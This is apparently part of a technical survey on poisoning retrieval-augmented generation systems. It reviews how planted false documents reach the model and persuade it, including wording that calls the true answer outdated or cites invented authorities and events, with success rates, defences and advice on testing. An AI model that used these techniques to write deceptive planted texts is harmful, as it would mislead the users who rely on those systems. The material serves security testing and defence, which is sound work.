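An attacker with white-box access can calculate how replacing one word with another would change the retrieval score. Zou and colleagues started from the question and used a method called HotFlip to replace words this way, which took about 26 seconds per text.

Tuning improved retrieval but made little difference to the answers. The retrieval score rose from 0.96 to 1.00 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on MS-MARCO, and was already 1.00 on HotpotQA. Across eight models and three datasets, the white-box attack had the higher attack success rate (ASR) in 11 of the 24 comparisons, the black-box attack had the higher rate in 10, and three were ties. These ASR results do not support Zou and colleagues' statement that the white-box attack is more effective in most cases. The largest gap was on MS-MARCO with LLaMA-2-13B, where the black-box attack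 scored 91% and the white-box attack 74%.

They suggest this may happen because HotFlip damages the meaning of the text and because a copy of the question beside the false claim helps the model connect the two. Munir and colleagues found that the white-box attack did modestly better on Natural Questions when the model read 50 texts, at about 74% against 67%.

Tuned wording can be more sensitive to how the system computes similarity. When Zou and colleagues switched from the dot product to cosine similarity on MS-MARCO, the retrieval score for the tuned white-box documents fell from 0.94 to 0.76 and their attack success rate fell from 90% to 83%, while the black-box scores rose slightly. Tuning may have raised some similarity scores partly by lengthening the documents' vectors, which helps only under the dot product.

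A tester who knows the target questions can therefore start with the black-box attack and lose little. This attack also worked with all three dense retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried, with retrieval scores between 0.89 and 1.00. White-box access matters more when the attacker does not know the question in advance, as in the attack by Zhong and colleagues.

### Keyword search, reranking and splitting

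Most of these experiments use a simpler retriever than companies do. Many commercial systems combine dense retrieval with keyword search, split documents into small pieces, and rescore the results before the model reads them.

Whether keyword search keeps out a planted text depends on how the text is written. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), a system that combined BM25 with dense retrieval blocked every attack that used pairs of documents tuned to the dense retriever. This fits the failure of Zhong and colleagues' passages against BM25, because wording tuned to one neural network need not share any words with the question. But Sung and colleagues found that texts that contained the question, and therefore all its words, reached the top ten of BM25 for every SciFact question and 87.6% of NFCorpus questions. Combining BM25 with latent semantic analysis did not help, with rates of 100% and 91%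 respectively. BGE-small, a modern dense retriever, returned them for 100% and 98.8%.

*RAGuard* (2026) seems to contradict this. On Natural Questions, BM25 had an attack success rate of zero when 5% to 20% of the texts were planted and 1.1% at 30%, compared with 2.9% to 10.1% for dense retrievers. But the planted texts were rewrites of existing ones that changed the meaning and kept most of the keywords, so they had no keyword advantage over the originals in BM25's ranking. Each rate is based on 33 to 190 questions, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

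Reranking means reordering the retrieved texts before the model sees them. Sung and colleagues tried maximal marginal relevance, which lowers the rank of texts that repeat each other. It did not reduce the share of questions with a planted text in the top ten. This is unsurprising, because the method keeps the highest-scoring text before it penalises any repetition, and one planted text in the top ten is enough for a question to count.

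Another kind of reranker is a neural network that takes the question and a passage together as input and scores how well the passage answers the question. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PoisonedRAG's black-box texts on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. With a plain retriever, the ASR was between 84% and 93%. When the system also split documents into chunks and reranked them, the ASR fell to between 12% and 17%.

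Splitting and reranking changed together, so that comparison does not show which one caused the fall. Nie and colleagues offer an explanation for each. Splitting may separate the part of the text that resembles the question from the part that makes the false claim, and the reranker gives higher scores to passages that answer the question clearly on their own. To measure the effect of splitting, they divided the similarity of a document's best chunk by the similarity of the whole document. With chunks of 128 characters, or roughly 20 words, the median ratio for PoisonedRAG was 0.319.

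That figure is hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG's usual texts. They start with the question, so a short chunk containing the question should resemble it about as closely as the whole text does. They are also only around 30 words long plus the question, so most would fit whole into a 512-character chunk, yet the measure was only about 0.7 at that size. The planted texts in this test may have been longer than usual. The result comes from one preprint and needs repeating with the two changes made separately.

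Even if the fall is real, an operator cannot count on it. Nie and colleagues also designed planted texts to withstand splitting and reranking, and these had an ASR of 89% to 96% on the same systems. Stricter relevance checks do not catch a false text that is relevant. Zou and colleagues tested CRAG, in which a small model grades the retrieved texts before the main model answers, and the black-box ASR was still 74% to 78%.

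A tester should add planted documents through the same route as genuine ones, so that the system splits them as usual, and record which texts remain after each retrieval stage. If the reranker removes a planted text, a different reranker could keep it.

### Corpus size

A planted text has to outrank the genuine texts on its subject, and a small test corpus may contain very few of them. Zou and colleagues searched complete collections, with 2,681,468 texts for Natural Questions, 5,233,329 for HotpotQA and 8,841,823 for MS-MARCO. They then planted texts for the same questions in the full set of 21 million Wikipedia passages. There, the black-box attack success rate was 95% for the Natural Questions set, 100% for HotpotQA and 94% for MS-MARCO, and the white-box rate ranged from 91% to 97%.

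The contents of the corpus mattered more than its total size. For the MS-MARCO questions, the black-box retrieval score rose from 0.89 in the original web collection to 0.95 in Wikipedia, although Wikipedia had more than twice as many texts. The web collection probably holds more pages that directly address everyday questions, such as how much a ballet dancer earns. A planted text has more competition when many genuine texts cover the same subject, though it may still rank above them. *BiRD* (2026) ranked five planted texts together with the 20 most relevant genuine ones for each question, and the planted texts clustered at the top.

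Lu and colleagues used much smaller indexes. They kept only the passages that each dataset links to the 100 target questions, which left 115 to 127 clean passages for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO. They then added 100 planted documents, one per question, which made up almost half of the Natural Questions index.

Retrieval also counted as successful if the top five contained any planted document, including one written for a different question. Five texts picked at random from such an index would meet that standard about 95% of the time on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA, so the reported rates of 99% to 100% are close to chance. The average share of planted texts in the top five on Natural Questions was also close to chance, at 45% to 47% for all five attacks compared, while planted texts made up 44% to 47% of the index.

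The MS-MARCO figures are more informative about retrieval. That index had about 90 clean passages per question, so random picks would have included a planted text only about 5% of the time, but the measured rates were between 66% and 88%. The top five held fewer than one planted text on average, so most of the hits were probably the document written for that question. This is why the product formula gives a sensible result there.

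The measured retrieval rate can depend on whether a tester counts any planted document or only those written for the question being asked. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for all NFCorpus questions at once, latent semantic analysis returned a document written for the question being asked in 80.5% of cases, but returned some planted document in 96.6%. To avoid counting documents planted for other questions, a tester can label each planted document with its question, or plant and remove the documents one question at a time.

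A small index can still show whether a model adopts a false claim it is given. On Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues' own document almost certainly reached the model nearly every time, so its ASR of 86% to 91% is close to a pure adoption rate. A small index also allows a fair comparison of two ways of wording a false claim, if both are tested on the same questions. However, the adoption rate may be too high for a full system. The index held only one or two genuine passages per question, so the other retrieved texts were documents planted for other questions or passages about unrelated subjects. In a full corpus, several genuine passages might contradict the false one.

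A small index cannot show how often a planted document would reach the top-k of a corpus with millions of texts. Lu and colleagues say that their main results do not measure retrieval over the complete collections. They ran a separate test on HotpotQA, adding randomly chosen background texts until the index held between 1,000 and 100,000 clean documents, and the ASR of their attack varied less than that of an older single-document attack. But 100,000 documents are about 2% of the full HotpotQA collection, and random additions rarely concern the subject of the question. A reduced corpus is a harder test if the tester searches the full collection for each target question and keeps only the few hundred highest-ranking texts. The planted document then competes with nearly all the texts that it would compete with in the full corpus.

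## Varying the share of false passages the model reads

The effect of a planted document that reaches the top-k depends partly on how many of the other retrieved texts are also planted. When Zou and colleagues made one of the five texts false on Natural Questions, PaLM 2 gave the target answer to 48% of the questions. With four false texts, it did so for 90%. An attack success rate (ASR) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the texts the model read was false.

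### Planted in the corpus, or read by the model

Papers on these attacks use three quantities that are easy to confuse: $N$, the number of texts planted in the corpus for one question; $m$, the number of those texts among the $k$ retrieved; and $m/k$, the share of false passages. The attacker chooses $N$ and the operator chooses $k$, while $m$ depends on the retriever and cannot exceed $N$ or $k$.

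If a planter adds five texts and the retriever returns all of them, they make up 100% of the passages the model reads at $k = 5$, 50% at $k = 10$, and 10% at $k = 50$. The planter has done the same work in all three cases, and the five texts are always about 0.0002% of the 2.7 million in the Natural Questions corpus. The planted percentage of the corpus therefore gives almost no information about what the model reads.

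The share is the same thing as precision, and recall is $m/N$. Putting both into the formula for the F1 score gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{N + k}$$

The score therefore depends on $N$ as well as on what the model reads, which makes it a poor substitute for the share:

| Planted ($N$) | Retrieved texts ($k$) | Planted texts retrieved ($m$) | Share ($m/k$) | Recall ($m/N$) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
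| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

An F1 score of 0.67 can mean that half of the retrieved texts are planted or that all of them are. With one planted text and $k = 5$, the score cannot exceed 0.33, even if that text is retrieved.

The symbols also vary between papers. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, $N$ stands for the number of retrieved texts, which most other papers call $k$. Some percentages are ambiguous too. *TrustRAG* (2025), which proposes a defence, defines its "poison rate" as the number of planted texts divided by the number of texts to be retrieved. A rate of 80% at $k = 5$ means the researchers put four false texts into the corpus. If the retriever returned only two of them, only 40% of the passages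 the model read would be false.

Planting more false passages does not always make an attack stronger. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026), which describes a method for detecting planted texts, notes that adding more of them to the corpus need not change the method's input if the retriever still returns the same number. The model's input need not change either. A tester should therefore record $m$ for every question, as well as $N$.

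### Changing N and k

Zou and colleagues separately varied the number of texts planted per question ($N$) and the number of passages retrieved ($k$). With $k$ fixed at 5, the attack success rate on Natural Questions rose until they planted five texts per question, then levelled off. Once planted texts make up all five retrieved passages, planting more can't increase the share of false passages the model reads.

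With $N$ fixed at 5, the ASR was high for every $k$ up to 5 and fell as $k$ grew beyond that. The retriever was still returning almost all the planted texts, so the fall came from the genuine texts retrieved alongside them. The researchers report very similar results for the other models they tried.

Even a tenfold increase in $k$ did not stop the attack. At $k = 50$, where about 10% of the retrieved texts were planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions and the white-box attack on 43%. Munir and colleagues also had a model read 50 texts, five of them planted, and measured an ASR of 70% on HotpotQA in their test of texts containing the exact question. ASR can therefore differ by almost 30 points between tests with the same dataset and the same share of planted texts.

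A planter who knows that the system reads 50 texts can plant more texts. Zou and colleagues found that the ASR at $k = 50$ rose again as $N$ increased. To fill half of the 50 places, the planter would need at least 25 texts, all of which would have to outrank most of the genuine texts on the subject. If each attempt had the same chance of success that Carlini and colleagues estimated for a single well-timed Wikipedia edit, about one in fifteen, planting 25 texts would take nearly 400 attempts on average.

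Planting many texts can also make them easier to spot. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested an attack on HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, behind a filter that groups texts with similar vectors and removes suspicious groups. The attack normally used ten planted texts per question. With 25, the ASR fell to 19%, although the retriever still returned more than 92% of the planted texts before filtering. According to the paper, 25 texts making the same claim form a dense cluster that the filter can separate from the rest. With such a filter, ASR may rise and then fall as $N$ increases.

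### One to five false texts among five

The clearest evidence on the share comes from a test in which Zou and colleagues set $m$, the number of false texts among the five that the model read, instead of leaving it to the retriever. They chose the false texts at random from the planted ones. The table gives the resulting ASR for PaLM 2.

| Dataset and attack | 1 false text | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
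| Natural Questions, black-box | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| Natural Questions, white-box | 40% | 67% | 83% | 92% | 97% |
| HotpotQA, black-box | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| HotpotQA, white-box | 51% | 75% | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO, black-box | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO, white-box | 35% | 56% | 75% | 87% | 93% |

The first false text has the largest effect, giving a black-box success rate of 49% averaged over the three datasets. The second adds 20 points, the third 14, the fourth 8 and the fifth 9. The rate does not jump suddenly at the third text, when false texts become a majority.

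These figures can test whether the model simply repeats the claim that appears in the most passages. With three false texts among five, at most two passages can support the true answer, so a model that only counted would always give the false one. PaLM 2 did so for 78% to 84% of questions in the black-box test. With four false texts, it did not give the false answer for 7% to 12% of questions. Badly written planted texts cannot explain much of this, because the model gave the false answer for 99% to 100% of questions when all five texts were false. When it did not give the false answer, the genuine passages, alone or together with the model's prior knowledge, outweighed a larger number of false ones.

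The other half of the table is less informative about whether a minority of false texts can override a genuine majority. One false text among five succeeded about half the time, but the four genuine passages may have been on the right subject without containing the answer. In those cases the false text offered the only answer, and a model that picked the answer found in the most passages would have given it too.

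The curve also shows why an average share can mislead. The overall ASR depends on how $m$ varies between questions:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \sum_{m=0}^{k} P(m)\, r(m)$$

where $P(m)$ is the proportion of questions for which the model reads exactly $m$ false texts, and $r(m)$ is the ASR at that number. This extends the earlier product formula, which covers a single planted document. Take the black-box row for Natural Questions and suppose that the model reads 2.5 false texts on average. If half of the questions have two and half have three, the ASR is the average of 76% and 84%, or 80%. If half have five and half have none, it is only a little over 50%. A tester who reports the average share should therefore also report how many questions had each value of $m$.

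The false passages that Zou and colleagues planted without the question fit this pattern. On Natural Questions, these passages filled slightly more than two of the five places on average, but their ASR was 69%, below the 76% in the table for exactly two. Leaving out the question may also have made them less persuasive.

### How many true passages there are to outvote

The share of false passages treats every text that is not planted as evidence against the false claim, but many of those texts are irrelevant. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* checked this by retrieving five texts from a clean corpus for each of 50 questions from Natural Questions and having GPT-4o mini judge which texts were relevant or implied the correct answer. Most questions had fewer than three such texts, and only a few had four.

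The sample is small, and a model did the judging, so the exact distribution may be off. Still, it suggests that a planter often faces one or two true passages rather than four. If $t$ is the number of retrieved texts that state the correct answer, a more useful figure than $m/k$ is

$$\frac{m}{m + t}$$

which is the planted share of the texts that offer an answer to the question. One false text among five, with two true ones, has a share of 20% by the usual measure but 33% by this one. Five false texts among 50, with five true ones, go from 10% to 50%. This may help to explain the result at $k = 50$. The texts ranked 20th or 40th for a question are less likely to contain the answer, so they dilute the false claim without contradicting it.

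The same researchers then added correct texts to the material. With one PoisonedRAG text per question and GPT-4o mini as the model, this lowered the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 69% to 14% according to their table, or to 1% according to their discussion. Attacks designed to succeed when false texts are in the minority still had a success rate of about 80% after correct texts were added.

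Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran a larger version of this test. For each of five standard question sets, they made expanded copies of the corpus by adding texts that contain the correct answers and closely match the questions. They ran the same attacks on the original and expanded versions. The table gives the results for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack on the originals and the medium-sized expansions.

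| Corpus | F1 of planted texts | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 62% | 27% |
| Natural Questions, expanded | 0.48 | 11% | 65% |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 81% | 13% |
| HotpotQA, expanded | 0.50 | 20% | 64% |

An F1 score of 1.00 is possible only if $N = k$, so here the score equals the share of retrieved texts that are planted. The added texts halved this share by pushing planted texts out of the top-k, and they also contradicted the planted texts that remained. Displacement alone would have lowered the ASR most if planted texts had filled every place for half of the questions and none for the rest. That would have halved the ASR, to about 31% on Natural Questions and 40% on HotpotQA. The measured rates were 11% and 20%, so contradiction probably caused a good part of the fall. This rough estimate assumes that each further false text raises the ASR by no more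 than the one before, which is roughly true of the figures for PaLM 2.

Comparing the two studies also suggests that the composition of the remaining texts can matter more than the share of false ones. In the test with PaLM 2, two or three false texts among five gave an ASR of 64% to 84% with the black-box texts. On the expanded corpora, a similar average share gave 11% to 20%. Some of the gap comes from differences in scoring, since Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge rather than substring matching, and their ASR was already lower on the original corpora.

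The two groups also seem to disagree about $k$. Zhang and colleagues report that most attacks on the original Natural Questions corpus stayed highly effective however many texts the model read, whereas Zou and colleagues found that effectiveness fell once $k$ exceeded $N$. The findings may be compatible, since an attack could weaken somewhat and still be "highly effective". On the expanded corpora, a larger $k$ retrieved more planted texts but did not raise the ASR, because it also retrieved more true texts.

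A tester can separate these effects by choosing the passages the model reads. For each question, the tester collects false passages, passages that state the correct answer, and irrelevant passages on a nearby subject, then combines them in fixed numbers. With $k = 5$ and at least one false passage, there are 15 combinations of $m$ and $t$, so 100 questions need 1,500 answers. A smaller set is enough to see whether the number of passages on each side affects the answer. Comparing a mix of one false and one true passage with a mix of one false and three true shows how much additional true passages help. Comparing one of each with two of each doubles the evidence while keeping the balance equal. In both comparisons, irrelevant passages should fill the remaining places so that the total length stays similar.

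### Repetition and independent sources

Five false passages may come from five authors or from one person posting the same claim five times. People normally give more weight to independent reports than to copies of one report. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

They used 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. To keep prior knowledge out of the test, they wrote questions about fictional people, places and organisations. Each question came with two tables that differed in only one detail, such as a person's nationality. The model had to choose between the two answers, labelled A and B, and they recorded the probability it assigned to each letter.

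They first asked each question without naming any source, then attached sources to the tables. The difference in probability measures the effect of the sources:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{without sources})$$

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Most preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The researchers then tested two social media reports of one answer against one government report of the other in three ways.

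| Evidence for the social media answer | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table naming both users as its sources | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Two users agreeing in a single table barely changed the models' preference for the government report. Repeating one user's table added no new source but reversed this preference in all 13 models. The effect of an apparent majority therefore came mostly from the repeated text, not from the number of sources. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source, as is common when a RAG system gives its model passages without saying where they came from.

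Schuster and colleagues also told the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original preference for the government source.

Earlier studies had not separated repeated sources from independent ones in this way. Schuster and colleagues write that experiments by Xie and colleagues (2024) and Jin and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to follow the majority of the passages they read. Wan and colleagues (2024) examined how the relevance and style of evidence affect whether models find it convincing.

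The result may not transfer directly to planted documents. The repeated tables were identical, but the texts in the PoisonedRAG attack express the same claim in different words. When Zou and colleagues filtered out exact duplicates, the attack success rate did not change, because there were none to remove. Rewording might weaken the effect of repetition, or strengthen it by making the texts look like separate reports. The forced choice is another limitation, since the models could not reason step by step or write that the sources disagree.

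Schuster and colleagues did give the models a third option, that the question could not be answered, although not in the tests with repeated tables. This was the honest response, since the two tables were equally plausible and neither had a named source, but most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters gave it an average probability of 0.2%, compared with 59.4% for Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. Models can therefore respond very differently to one false and one true passage, so testers should score refusals separately here too.

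A model that follows the majority of its passages can be wrong even when nobody has planted anything. Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, give the example of a question asking when Michael Jordan was born. Some documents are about the basketball player, born in 1963, one is about a professor with the same name, born in 1956, and another gives a false date, 1998. A good answer includes both real dates and leaves out the false one, even though the professor's date appears in no more documents than the false date.

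Wang and colleagues built 500 such questions. Each has one to three valid answers, one to three documents supporting each answer, up to two documents in which they replaced the correct answer with a false one, and up to two irrelevant documents. On average, a question has 5.53 documents, of which 3.84 support a valid answer. The best standard system, based on Llama-3.3-70B, gave a fully correct response to only 32.6% of the questions. All the standard systems did worse as the number of documents supporting each answer became more uneven.

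These scores do not measure the ASR, because a system also fails a question if it leaves out a valid answer. They are mainly useful to testers as a warning about question choice. If a question has two correct answers, a count of "true" and "false" passages will misclassify some genuine ones.

### Order and length

Language models can also favour a passage because of its place in the prompt. To cancel this out, Schuster and colleagues presented every pair of tables in both orders. Models more influenced by position tended to show weaker preferences between sources, so a test with only one order could make a position effect look like a judgement about the evidence.

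Position is harder to control in a RAG system because the order of the passages is not random. A system that ranks passages by retrieval score will usually put the planted ones together near the top, as in the rankings that *BiRD* examined. Shuffling the passages shows the average effect of the false ones, which may differ from their effect in that system, so both versions are worth running. With one false passage among five, the tester can place it in each position, which takes 500 answers for 100 questions. Two false passages can occupy ten pairs of positions.

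When Zou and colleagues put the false claim before the copy of the question in the planted text, instead of after it, the black-box attack success rate changed from 97% to 96% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 96% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 94% on MS-MARCO. Success rates also stayed similar when they made the false claim longer or shorter than its usual 30 words.

Both tests used five planted texts and $k = 5$, so nearly everything the model read was planted. With so little genuine text to compete with, any advantage of a longer or better-ordered claim would have been hard to see. Length could matter more when false passages are in the minority. A planted text of 40 words beside four genuine passages of 100 words makes up 20% of the passages but only 9% of the words. No result here shows which percentage better predicts the answer, so a careful test would give the false and true passages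 the same length.

### Newer models

The table for one to five false texts shows results for PaLM 2, a model from 2023. Later models have results only at a share of about 20%. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested four GPT models with one black-box PoisonedRAG text per question and $k = 5$. The retriever returned the planted text for 97% to 100% of questions, so one of the five passages was false nearly every time.

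| Dataset | PaLM 2 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 54% | 58% | 69% | 52% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 60% | 77% | 83% | 67% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 55% | 57% | 69% | 61% |

The PaLM 2 column comes from Zou and colleagues, who used different planted texts and put them directly among the five passages, so small differences between it and the other columns mean little. The GPT columns are more comparable with each other. GPT-4o mini was the most easily misled on every dataset. GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on Natural Questions and slightly worse on the other two, but these differences are too small to tell from chance with 100 questions. The later GPT models showed no clear gain over GPT-3.5 Turbo in resisting a single false passage.

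Operators have since moved on to newer models, including reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. There is some reason to expect reasoning models to do better, since a model that compares passages explicitly might notice that two of them disagree, but the evidence is thin. Nie and colleagues tested six models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and PoisonedRAG usually succeeded on all of them with a plain retriever. That result covers only one set-up and doesn't show how the success rate changes with the share of false passages.

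*AdversarialCoT* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, with a Qwen model of the same size trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Each question has one planted document and the model reads five texts, so the share of false passages is 20% at most. The design is worth copying because the researchers report retrieval and adoption separately and checked every final answer by hand, but it tests only one share of false passages.

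*InceptionRAG* varied the number of planted texts, on newer models as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its linked false documents come in pairs, so the smallest attack uses two. That attack already succeeded more than 91% of the time on Natural Questions and more than 92% on HotpotQA, so adding documents could raise the rate only slightly. The test therefore shows that two documents were enough for this attack, but it can't show how the models respond as false passages go from a minority to a majority.

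There appears to be no published curve of ASR against $m/k$ for the leading models of 2025 and 2026, with or without reasoning, although one may have been overlooked. An operator can measure the curve for a particular model with fairly few answers. For 100 questions, testing each count from one to five false texts takes 500 answers, and the baseline with no false text takes another 100.

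## Testing whether one document is enough

One plain false passage misled the GPT models described earlier on at least half of the questions. Several single-document attacks published since 2025 succeed more often than this. In most of them, the false text includes the true answer and a reason why it no longer holds. A tester who plants only plain false claims may therefore overestimate how well a system resists such attacks.

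### Why one text can outweigh several

Suppose four retrieved passages correctly credit Greg Wise as Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, and one planted passage names Hugh Grant. If the planted passage contains nothing else, the other four count against it. But if it adds that older cast lists credited Wise by mistake and that an archive has since corrected them, the four genuine passages look like copies of the old lists, and a reader who believes this story has no reason to count them.

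Probability theory makes the difference clearer. For an ideal reader who treats the passages as independent, the odds on the two answers are

$$\frac{P(\text{Grant} \mid \text{passages})}{P(\text{Wise} \mid \text{passages})} = \frac{P(\text{Grant})}{P(\text{Wise})} \times r_0 \times r^{\,t}$$

Here $r_0$ is the weight of the planted passage and $t$ is the number of genuine passages that name Wise. The factor $r$ is the probability of such a genuine passage if Grant is the right answer, divided by its probability if Wise is. If $r$ is 1/4, four genuine passages multiply the odds on Grant by 1/256. If the reader accepts that old sources would name Wise whichever answer is right, $r$ is close to 1, and even twenty passages don't change the odds much.

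Nobody has shown that language models do anything like this calculation. But it predicts that adding true passages should weaken a plain false claim much more than one that explains those passages away, and this can be tested. Retrieval also gives a model some reason to accept such explanations, because developers use it partly to supply facts newer than the training data.

### Calling the true answer outdated

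The simplest version is CorruptRAG, the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The attacker needs to know the question and its true answer but has no access to the retriever or the corpus. As in PoisonedRAG, the planted text opens with the question so that it ranks highly. The rest describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as confirmed by newer data. The text contains no command to the model.

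The researchers tested a fixed wording and a version that GPT-4o mini rewrote into more natural prose. They used the same setup as for the single PoisonedRAG texts, with one planted text per question and $k = 5$. On Natural Questions, the two versions had an attack success rate (ASR) of 85% to 97% across the four GPT models, compared with 52% to 69% for PoisonedRAG.

Retrieval does not explain the gap. With GPT-4o mini, the retriever returned the fixed-wording text for 98% of questions and the PoisonedRAG text for 99%. Rearranging the product formula gives the share of retrieved texts that the model adopted:

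$$\text{CorruptRAG: } \frac{0.97}{0.98} \approx 0.99 \qquad \text{PoisonedRAG: } \frac{0.69}{0.99} \approx 0.70$$

The ASR also stayed roughly the same when the researchers raised $k$ from 5 to 30, which made the planted text one passage in thirty. This fits the odds argument only loosely, since many lower-ranked passages don't contain the true answer. Adding correct passages is a better test. In the experiment described earlier, adding them made the plain false claim fail on most questions, but CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

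In one published example, the question was who hosted and won the first football World Cup. The planted text called Uruguay an outdated answer, and GPT-4o mini answered "Brazil". In this case at least, a claim to be recent worked even though the tournament took place in 1930 and its host and winner could not have changed since.

The size of CorruptRAG's advantage over PoisonedRAG depends on how the answers are scored. On MS-MARCO with GPT-4o mini, substring matching gave success rates of 89% for CorruptRAG's fixed-wording text and 58% for PoisonedRAG. When the researchers checked the answers by hand, the rates were 92% and 73%, which narrowed the gap from 31 points to 19. For their main results, they used a model to judge whether each response contained the target answer, even if the response didn't present it as true. A reply that reported both the correct answer and the target answer could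 therefore count as a success, and a planted text that mentions both probably makes such replies more common.

### A chain of evidence and an authority

*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AuthChain, which adds support for the false answer instead of dismissing the true one. A language model first lists what the question asks for, the people and things it mentions, and how they are related. If the question is which 1987 film was Danny DeVito's first as a director, the list would include DeVito, the year and his directing for the first time. The model then writes a passage, which the paper calls a chain of evidence, that gives the false answer and covers every item on the list. It revises the passage until a check finds nothing missing. Finally, it adds a statement that a suitable institution has recently confirmed the answer.

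Each part could influence a model for a different reason. Genuine passages often contain only one of the facts needed to answer a complicated question, so a model given a passage with all of them does not have to combine several passages. The authority may work because models give more weight to named sources, as Schuster and colleagues found. A recent date may lead the model to rely less on what it learned in training.

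The researchers tested one planted document per question on six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, with the complete collections and $k = 5$. They also tested the two parts separately. The table averages the ASR over the six models. Each adoption rate is the ASR divided by the retrieval rate.

| Planted text | Measure | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Retrieved | 97% | 100% | 93% |
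| | Adopted if retrieved | 58% | 60% | 48% |
| | ASR | 56% | 60% | 45% |
| Chain of evidence only | Retrieved | 93% | 99% | 89% |
| | Adopted if retrieved | 66% | 73% | 64% |
| | ASR | 62% | 73% | 57% |
| Authority only | Retrieved | 65% | 99% | 68% |
| | Adopted if retrieved | 85% | 78% | 85% |
| | ASR | 55% | 77% | 58% |
| Both | Retrieved | 94% | 98% | 91% |
| | Adopted if retrieved | 83% | 89% | 90% |
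| | ASR | 78% | 87% | 82% |

On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, the authority text's ASR was no higher than that of the chain of evidence. But the retriever missed the authority text for about a third of those questions, and when the text was retrieved, the model adopted its claim about 85% of the time. On these datasets, the chain of evidence seems to have helped mainly by getting the document retrieved, while the authority did more to make the model accept the claim. The adoption figures may overstate the authority text's effect, because it may have reached the top five mainly on questions with few competing genuine passages. On HotpotQA, where the retriever returned nearly every text, combining the two still did better than either alone.

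Chang and colleagues also chose 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without documents and changed the correct answer in genuine documents to a false one. They compared these false documents with versions that also cited an authority, while varying the share of correct documents beside them.

| Model | False document | Half correct | Two-thirds correct | Three-quarters correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
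| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 38% | 15% | 8% |
| | With authority | 72% | 52% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | Plain | 41% | 16% | 17% |
| | With authority | 55% | 40% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | Plain | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| | With authority | 56% | 44% | 46% |

When three-quarters of the documents were correct, GPT-4o almost never followed the plain false document but followed the version that invoked an authority nearly half the time. The authority version's attack success rate also barely changed as the share of correct documents rose from two-thirds to three-quarters. This is good evidence that a model can follow a false document over a correct majority even when it probably knows the answer.

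AuthChain's attack success rate on GPT-3.5 fell when the target question came after three rounds of related questions and answers. It dropped from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA, from 74% to 54% on MS-MARCO, and from 74% to 57% on Natural Questions. The researchers suggest that the earlier exchanges supplied evidence for the true answer. Testers who ask every question in a fresh conversation may therefore overstate the risk for a chatbot used for longer conversations. Rewording the question had less effect, ranging from a 6-point fall to a 5-point rise.

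### Invented events and a list of authorities

In ToxicRAG, Lu and colleagues dismiss the true answer and also give a reason for the change. A language model invents a few events that supposedly overturned the old answer, lists institutions that now support the new one, and turns these into a paragraph of up to 220 words. For the Willoughby question, the model invents the discovery of studio contracts that correct a mistake in the cast list, after which several film archives credit Grant. If a model given only this paragraph does not repeat the false answer, the paragraph is revised, up to twice.

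An invented event gives the reader a cause for the change, and a list of institutions looks like agreement among independent sources. Some successful examples were absurd, including one in which the model answered that a sprained wrist lets a person fly. Lu and colleagues picked their examples by hand, so the examples do not show how often a model accepts something so implausible.

ToxicRAG's attack success rate ranged from 61% to 91% across three datasets and four models. It beat the best rival attack by up to 11 points and tied with it in one of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the indexes were small, so the results do not show how ToxicRAG would perform on a larger model with a full corpus.

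Asking for 25 authorities instead of 5, or allowing more revisions, made little difference to the ASR. Some shorter documents did worse than those of 150 to 250 words. Lu and colleagues did not test the paragraph without the events or without the authorities, and they acknowledge not fully equalising document length across attacks. Part of ToxicRAG's advantage could therefore come from its longer text, which takes up more of what the model reads.

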